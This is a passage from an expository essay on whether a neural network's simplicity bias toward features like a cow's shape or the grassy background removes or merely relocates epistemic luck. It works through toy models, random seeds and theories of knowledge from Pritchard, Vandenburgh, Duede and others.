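where n is the number of training examples. A is large when the training data say little about the properties that matter in the new circumstances, and B depends on how the simplicity penalty pulls on the true model. Halving the gap makes the second term four times as large. The theorem also assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, so that a given photograph keeps the same correct label.

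This does extend to the beach, but only on the premise that the correct rule is the simplest. The learner never sees labels from the new circumstances, so if the grass rule were the simplest, the same procedure would settle on it, and more data would make that outcome more reliable.

Ge and colleagues also treat the case where other models can be almost as simple as the true one. Their theorem then requires those models to be almost identical to it. For example, if the condition applies to score gaps as large as 0.5, a model that scores 0.5 worse than the true one can have weights no more than about 0.002 away from the true weights. The shape and grass rules behave very differently, so a near tie in simplicity between them would be hard to reconcile with this condition.

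The evidence for the premise is limited. Ge and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of circles with four of the eight possible combinations of size, colour and background, and it produced the other four correctly. To study why, they represented the combinations as points in three-dimensional space and trained a small network to return inputs near four of the points unchanged. The network also did this near the other four.

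They then trained comparison networks to return points near the first four unchanged but give wrong outputs for points near the rest. In 80 trials they moved the outputs to random positions, in 20 they swapped the outputs among the eight points, and in others they partly or wholly reversed them. The comparison networks consistently had larger weights than the original, so by that measure the intended rule was simpler than these alternatives. But the researchers made most of the alternatives by scrambling the right answers, which was likely to make them complicated. The experiment included no shortcut like grass, which rivals the intended rule because it is easy to learn.

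The two-feature cow model is a reason for caution about this measure, because the pure shape rule is not the simplest solution at either of the scales tried. At the original scale, using shape alone requires a squared weight norm of 0.111, while the mixture that gradient descent finds, with 10% grass, requires 0.100. When the grass measurement is ten times larger, the smallest solution relies mainly on grass and has a squared norm of about 0.009. The premise therefore fails even at the original scale, where the mixture happens to recognise the cow on the beach.

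A different premise is that rules based on causes become simpler relative to their rivals as the data cover more varied circumstances. A cow's shape is much the same everywhere, while a rule based on scenery would need a correction for each new kind of place. Suppose each correction adds 80 bits to the 100-bit grass rule. After seven corrections, the rule takes 660 bits, more than the 600 for the shape rule.

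This is plausible, but the data have to vary in the right way. Photographs from twenty farms don't help if they all show cows on grass. Once the data include cows on beaches, the plain grass rule is less accurate than the shape rule, so the developer doesn't need simplicity to choose between those two rules.

More varied training data can sometimes help even when both solutions still fit it equally well. For example, a wider range of centre-embedded statements led Qin and colleagues' networks to the hierarchical rule. If those statements worked by making the hierarchical rule easier to add, then training a cow detector to trace animals' outlines as well might make shape easier to add too. But other statements pushed the networks towards the linear rule, so the developer would still need to know which extra task favours the feature she wants.

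## Does a predictable choice remove luck or make it systematic?

Even without a general reason to trust simple rules, a developer may face a task where the simplest rule is the right one. Suppose shape is a simpler cue than grass for her network, so nearly every seed gives her a working cow detector. Her success hardly looks like luck, because she can repeat it. But a surveyor who wants a pasture detector would get the same network, so perhaps the developer is lucky that she wanted to find cows.

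Some theories of knowledge bear on both reactions, but philosophers developed them mostly for examples of people looking at clocks, barns and thermometers. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) applies one of these theories to trained models, but not to simplicity bias or random seeds. Extending the theories to those topics takes some extrapolation, and the philosophers might not accept the results.

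### If every run succeeds, where is the luck?

The argument that a predictable choice removes luck has three premises:

1. Simplicity bias leads nearly every run to the same feature.
2. On this task, that feature is the core one.
3. A success that could not easily have been a failure is not luck.

If the bias is that consistent and favours the core feature, nearly every run produces a network that recognises cows on beaches. The developer could not easily have got a worse network, so she was not lucky.

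"Nearly every" may be too weak, however. Pritchard argues that luck depends on how much would have to change for things to turn out differently, not just on the odds. Someone with a ticket for a national lottery will almost certainly lose, but she would win if a few balls fell differently. The odds against Pritchard winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres are about as long, but far more would have to change for him to win. He takes this difference to explain why the ticket holder can't know from the odds alone that she has lost, although she can know it from a reliable newspaper, even if a misprint is more likely than a win.

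Drawing a random seed is much like drawing a lottery number. In the two-feature cow model with small starting weights, roughly one seed in 80,000 produces a network that gets the cow on the beach wrong, and the developer would draw such a seed if just one number were different. If Pritchard is right, the developer can't know that her network works just because nearly all seeds produce networks that do. She needs something like the lottery result in the newspaper, such as a test on a few photographs of beaches. The problem disappears only if no seed leads to the grass rule.

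The argument also assumes that the developer wants to find cows. That seems reasonable for a farmer who has never wanted anything else. Pritchard's account of luck holds the relevant starting conditions fixed (the lottery stays fair, and the same person still buys a ticket), and the farmer's purpose could be one of those conditions. The assumption seems less reasonable for a company that uses one training recipe on whatever its customers send.

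### Why the luck may only have moved

The opposing argument starts from the fact that, with the same seed, the surveyor's training run would be identical to the developer's. It then runs:

1. Training would have picked the simplest feature whether or not it was the core one.
2. So the fact that shape is the core feature does not explain why training picked it.
3. If nothing else connects the choice with the task, the match between them is a coincidence.
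4. Someone who succeeds by coincidence succeeds by luck.

On this view, simplicity bias removes seed luck and leaves fit luck, the luck of having a task that suits the bias.

Broncano-Berrocal's *Is Lucky Belief Justified?* gives a case that supports the step from coincidence to luck. Adam sees a branch that looks like a snake and concludes that there is a snake in the tree. There is one, hidden behind the trunk, and it has always lived there and always will. Adam's belief could not easily have been false, but the branch that convinced him has no connection to the snake that makes him right, so he is right by luck. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that a coincidence is still a coincidence when both halves of it are stable. The simplicity bias and the farmer's interest in cows are both stable too, so their agreement can still be a coincidence.

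An account of luck based on what could easily have gone wrong can partly accommodate this. Pritchard discusses a person who forms a true mathematical belief by flipping a coin. That belief could not have been false, but the same method would easily have produced false beliefs about other statements, and Pritchard counts those errors too. Adam's method would presumably mislead him about other trees. Similarly, "train with this recipe and trust the result" might be safe for cows and still mislead the developer about her next project.

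The first step of the coincidence argument proves less than it seems to. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) describes Ernie, who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats and believes, a few minutes later, that it is in the basement. He would have believed this even if the bag had got stuck. Most people would still say he knows where the bag is, provided the chute works properly. But if the chute has a snag that could easily have caught the bag, he doesn't know, even if the bag got past it.

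The developer was lucky only if there was a realistic chance that she would face a task where the simplest feature is spurious. It isn't enough that she would have trusted her network even if shape had been the wrong feature. The bias must also be unconnected to the task. If people kept a training recipe because it had worked for recognising objects, its suitability for recognising cows is not pure coincidence.

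### Two recipes that succeed half the time

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of luck. On every task, recipe A learns the true rule with half of its seeds, while recipe B always learns the simplest rule, which is the true one in half of the tasks people might set. Over all tasks and seeds, both recipes succeed half the time.

Suppose a developer trains one network with each recipe, and both learn the true rule. The table gives the chance that she would still have succeeded if something had been different. For recipe A, that chance depends on whether a seed that works for one task also works for the others.

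| What changes | Recipe A, same seeds work for every task | Recipe A, different seeds work for each task | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The task | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The seed and the task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The photograph | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If only the seed could easily have been different, her success was lucky with recipe A but not with recipe B. If only the task could easily have been different, her success was lucky with recipe B but not with recipe A, at least when recipe A's good seeds work for every task. Changing the photograph would not affect her success with either recipe, because a network that has learned the true rule gets every photograph right.

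In practice, both the seed and the task might have been different. Suppose that a share q of the nearby possibilities change only the task, and the rest change only the seed. Starting from a success, the share of those possibilities in which she still succeeds is

recipe A, same seeds for every task: (1 + q)/2

recipe B: 1 − q/2

If one possibility in ten changes the task (q = 0.1), these are 55% for recipe A and 95% for recipe B. If nine in ten do, the figures swap. When different seeds work for each task, recipe A stays at 50% whatever q is, and recipe B never does worse than A. For the farmer, q might be close to zero, but for the company with many customers it could be large.

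The recipes also differ in how easily a developer can discover a failure. If she trains five networks with recipe A, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they all learn the same rule. Otherwise they disagree about cows on beaches, which she can see without labels for the beach photographs. With a few labels, she can then pick a network that works, and there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the five does. Five networks trained with recipe B always agree, whether they are right or wrong, so she can't detect or replace a bad rule by retraining.

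### Is a high success rate enough?

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. As Vandenburgh reports, Durán and Formanek developed a version for computer models called computational reliabilism. It requires a model to be reliable in the setting where people use it, which a good test score may not establish. Other evidence could include a history of successful use, signs of robustness, or support from subject experts.

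Reliabilism's implications for recipe B depend on how we describe the process. Training with recipe B on photographs of cows gives the true rule every time if shape is the simplest feature, but training with recipe B in general gives it half the time. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Here it is much the same as the difficulty of deciding which other tasks the developer could easily have faced, so reliabilism doesn't avoid that difficulty.

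Even with a fixed description, the developer needs evidence of reliability. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists can't get this evidence from test scores alone, because of underspecification and because trained models are too opaque for anyone to check whether their inductive biases suit the real world. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but on other grounds.

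The history of instruments suggests what those grounds could be. People used mercury thermometers long before they could explain why mercury expands, and Galileo improved his telescopes without understanding refraction. Duede says people could justifiably trust these instruments because a stable physical process connected each one to what it measured, and people had established the limits within which it worked. Duede denies that a trained network is this kind of instrument, because its output comes from a learned procedure rather than a direct causal link to the world.

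That contrast seems too sharp for a network attached to a camera, where a cow in the field does affect the output. But the analogy suggests a better way to state the problem with simplicity bias. Researchers can measure the bias by experiment, as people once measured the expansion of mercury, and become very good at predicting which feature a network will use. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, which is what its user wants to know. The developer wants to know which feature is core, but recipe B selects a feature based on simplicity. However regular the bias is, she also needs evidence that simpler features tend to be core on tasks like hers.

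Vandenburgh argues that reliability isn't enough for trust. In a well-known legal example, a bus causes a crash, and the only evidence of who owned it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming Blue Bus in every such case would usually be right, but a court shouldn't punish the company on that basis, and nobody knows that it was responsible. A developer seems to be in the same position if her evidence that her network uses shape is that 80% of seeds lead to networks that do. Making the bias stronger removes that worry about seeds, but a similar worry arises if she then trusts the network because simple rules are right for 80% of tasks.

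### Could the network easily have been wrong?

Vandenburgh proposes that a model deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, which requires those outputs to be safe. A correct output is safe only if the model is also correct in similar situations where it gives the same output. Suppose a model correctly labels a gull on water. One can test whether that answer was safe by putting a warbler in front of the same water. If the model still outputs "gull", its correct answer was unsafe, however accurate the model is in ordinary use.

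A safe model doesn't have to ignore the background entirely. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and outputs 1 if z is above 0.5. The value of y affects z but never the answer, since z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1. The original two-feature cow model is similar. Grass supplied a tenth of its output, but it still recognised the fully visible cow on the beach.

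Vandenburgh also warns against measuring the distance between situations by the distance between data points. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, most of the pixels in a chest X-ray change, though the situation hardly does. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the images would be identical but the situations would be very far apart. This supports the argument that regularity removes luck, because the fact that the developer and the surveyor have identical photographs doesn't mean she could easily have had his task.

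The likelihood of a situation can matter too. In another of Vandenburgh's examples, a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Its positive results can be safe where SARS is very rare, but where SARS is common even the correct ones are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been someone with SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if it is likely enough, given the model's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector flags everyone with either disease and nobody else, and that a possibility must be at least 5% likely to count as nearby. If there is one SARS patient for every 999 with Covid, only 0.1% of positive results are wrong, which is below the threshold. If there is one for every four, 20% are wrong, and the detector no longer gives anybody knowledge that a patient has Covid.

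The gull test and the SARS test can conflict. A network might learn the grass rule on a farm where only one pasture photograph in 10,000 has no cow in it. If we remove the cow from a photograph and keep the grass, the network still outputs "cow", so it fails the gull test. But the probability of an empty pasture is far below the 5% threshold, so by the SARS test the farmer can know that there are cows in the photographs. Vandenburgh acknowledges that it is hard to say when an animal and its background count as independent, and suggests that one reason to count them as independent is that somebody could change either one separately. A developer who accepts the probability threshold has little reason to worry about fit luck while conditions on the farm stay the same, but one who accepts the gull test has to worry about which feature the network uses even if it never makes a mistake.

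Both tests examine a finished network. A network that has learned the shape rule passes them whether or not every seed would have led to that rule, so the tests can't distinguish a success with recipe A from one with recipe B. We can count seed luck only if we treat the training run as part of how the developer forms her belief.

### Does the success come from an ability?

Two of the cases Broncano-Berrocal discusses suggest opposite answers to whether the training run should count. In one, God tosses a coin to decide whether Adam will be able to see. Adam gets his sight, opens his eyes and knows that there are apple trees around him. He was lucky to get the ability, but that doesn't make each use of it lucky. In the other, from John Greco, a careless student picks a method on a whim to solve a maths problem. The method happens to be correct and gives the right answer. It is perfectly reliable,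 but the student could just as well have picked a wrong one and so doesn't know the answer.

A finished network is like Adam's eyes, because its weights stay the same however it got them. Someone who has used it successfully on varied photographs for years has little reason to care about the seed. A developer who has just trained it is more like the student. With recipe A, she has no more reason to believe that this network learned the true rule than she would if she had used another seed.

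With recipe B, she is like a student who knows only one method and uses it for every problem. On a problem that suits the method, the student gets the right answer every time. Broncano-Berrocal distinguishes between how reliable a method is and how reliably someone selects a reliable method. The student's method is perfectly reliable on this problem, but the student selects the right method for only half of all problems. Greco's diagnosis applies to a careless student who could easily have used the wrong method. It doesn't apply here if the problem is fixed, so Greco's test alone might not rule out knowledge. It would still be odd to give full credit to a student who can't tell which problems the method suits.

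Pritchard holds that knowledge requires ability as well as safety, and uses a helpful demon to show that one can have safety without ability. Someone forms beliefs in a way that would normally make them false, but the demon changes the facts to match each belief. The beliefs can't go wrong, yet their success has nothing to do with the believer's abilities. In the best-known case of this kind, which Pritchard has discussed often, a man called Temp reads a thermometer that is broken and moves at random. Somebody hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature matches the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp is always right, but the thermometer isn't responding to the temperature. (Christoph Kelp has argued that Pritchard's own theory should count Temp as knowing, so the verdict is disputed.)

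Simplicity bias could succeed in the same backwards way. Suppose a colleague secretly checks every project and passes the developer only those where the simplest rule is correct. Recipe B would then work with every seed and on every task she could easily get. But the colleague would deserve the credit for her success, for fitting the tasks to the bias. If that is right, regularity isn't sufficient for knowledge. The same thing could happen without a colleague if people published the tasks where a recipe worked and dropped the others.

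Lehrer's Mr Truetemp raises a different doubt. A surgeon implants a tiny thermometer and computer in his head, which give him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know the device exists, finds the thoughts only slightly puzzling and never checks them against a thermometer. The facts shape his beliefs, as they didn't for Temp, but Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know the temperature. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* suggests that he lacks a skill, since he has never practised telling the temperature as an archer practises shooting. He also shows no curiosity or care about where the thoughts come from, though the surgery is to blame. According to *Belief Ownership without Authorship*, it seems to be Truetemp's good luck that his beliefs are reliable at all.

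A developer who sees a perfect held-out score and never checks which feature her network uses is in a similar position to Truetemp, except that she could check. If the network happens to use shape, each correct answer does depend on the cow. But from her point of view, it is lucky that the answers depend on the cow rather than the grass.

The case against Truetemp is weaker than it looks, though. *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* (James Beebe) describes real people who acquired new senses and needed a long, difficult period to adjust. The surgeon would have had to give Truetemp all the neural circuits and skills that such people develop, and Beebe finds that readers who realise this no longer think Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified. *The instability of philosophical intuitions* (Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 2008) also reports that people were less willing to say that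 Truetemp knows if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge. Temp is better evidence that regularity isn't enough, because the objection to his case doesn't depend on how much he understands about his own mind.

### Can people know what they could easily have got wrong?

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, gives the example of Fahim, who walks into a gallery with red walls and believes they are red. The owner had planned to paint them white and make them look red with spotlights, but a shop assistant sold her blue paint by mistake, so she left the walls and the lights alone. Fahim could easily have been wrong, but Guindon thinks he obviously knows the colour of the walls, because he is right thanks to his own abilities.

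The main argument doesn't depend on that verdict. It compares knowledge with other achievements that exclude luck. For example, a woman runs into a smoke-filled building to save her dog, which is the right thing to do because her elderly neighbours happen to be out. If they had been at home, she would still have saved the dog first, which would have been wrong. Guindon argues that she deserves credit even though she could easily have done wrong. If moral credit and justified belief are compatible with this kind of luck, we should expect knowledge to be compatible with it too, unless someone can explain why knowledge is different.

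Guindon also finds the usual argument for safety circular. Its supporters often appeal to a driver who sees the only real barn in an area full of fake ones. They say he doesn't know it is a barn because his belief could easily have been false, then conclude from his lack of knowledge that knowledge requires safety. People's judgments about such cases vary, and Guindon cites a study in which older people were less likely to say the driver knows.

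Pritchard had already granted part of this. In one example, someone drinks pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if her ticket had lost. Pritchard agrees that the drinker's correct belief that the water is pure is a real achievement, but denies that it is knowledge, because knowledge would then be compatible with a high risk of error. The two sides therefore largely agree about what happened and disagree about whether to call it knowledge. A developer deciding whether to deploy a network should care about the risk of error either way.

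The objection affects the two recipes differently. In Guindon's examples, the person's abilities stay the same in the nearby possibilities, and only the surroundings change. That resembles fit luck, where the bias stays the same but the task suits it less. With recipe A, a different seed would have changed the network itself, as if Fahim might easily have had worse eyesight. Someone who accepts Guindon's argument could therefore excuse the luck in recipe B more readily than the luck in recipe A, but would first have to show that recipe B's success comes from an ability.

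### Every learner has some bias

The best reply to the coincidence argument is that its standard for luck would rule out all inductive knowledge. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that any learner that does well on some tasks will do badly on others. So if a success counts as luck whenever the same bias would have failed on another task, every inductive success is luck.

A similar demand appears in the theory of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes the view that knowledge requires evidence that guarantees the truth. This requirement would eliminate much of the luck, but it would also eliminate empirical knowledge, because our evidence about the world never guarantees the truth. Most philosophers therefore accept that people can know things on weaker evidence.

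Vandenburgh points out that a trickster could also fool human vision by dressing up mules as zebras or building fake barns. We can still recognise zebras and barns, because such tricks are rare. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't call the farmer lucky just because simplicity bias would fail on some task.

This reply works against anyone who demands a bias that suits every possible task. But the coincidence argument can rest on a weaker requirement, that the bias have some connection to the kind of task at hand. Human vision meets this requirement because evolution and experience have adapted our eyes and brains to the objects around us. A training recipe that people have refined on photographs of objects partly meets it, but not when the photographs leave open whether the model should recognize cows or pastures.

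The developer can supply the missing connection herself. She wants to find cows, so she adds photographs of cows on beaches and of empty pastures, labeled by whether they show a cow. The surveyor wants to find pastures, so he adds the same photographs but labels them by whether they show a pasture. If training then gives her the shape rule and him the grass rule, what each wanted helps explain the rule each got, even though both used the same recipe with the same bias.
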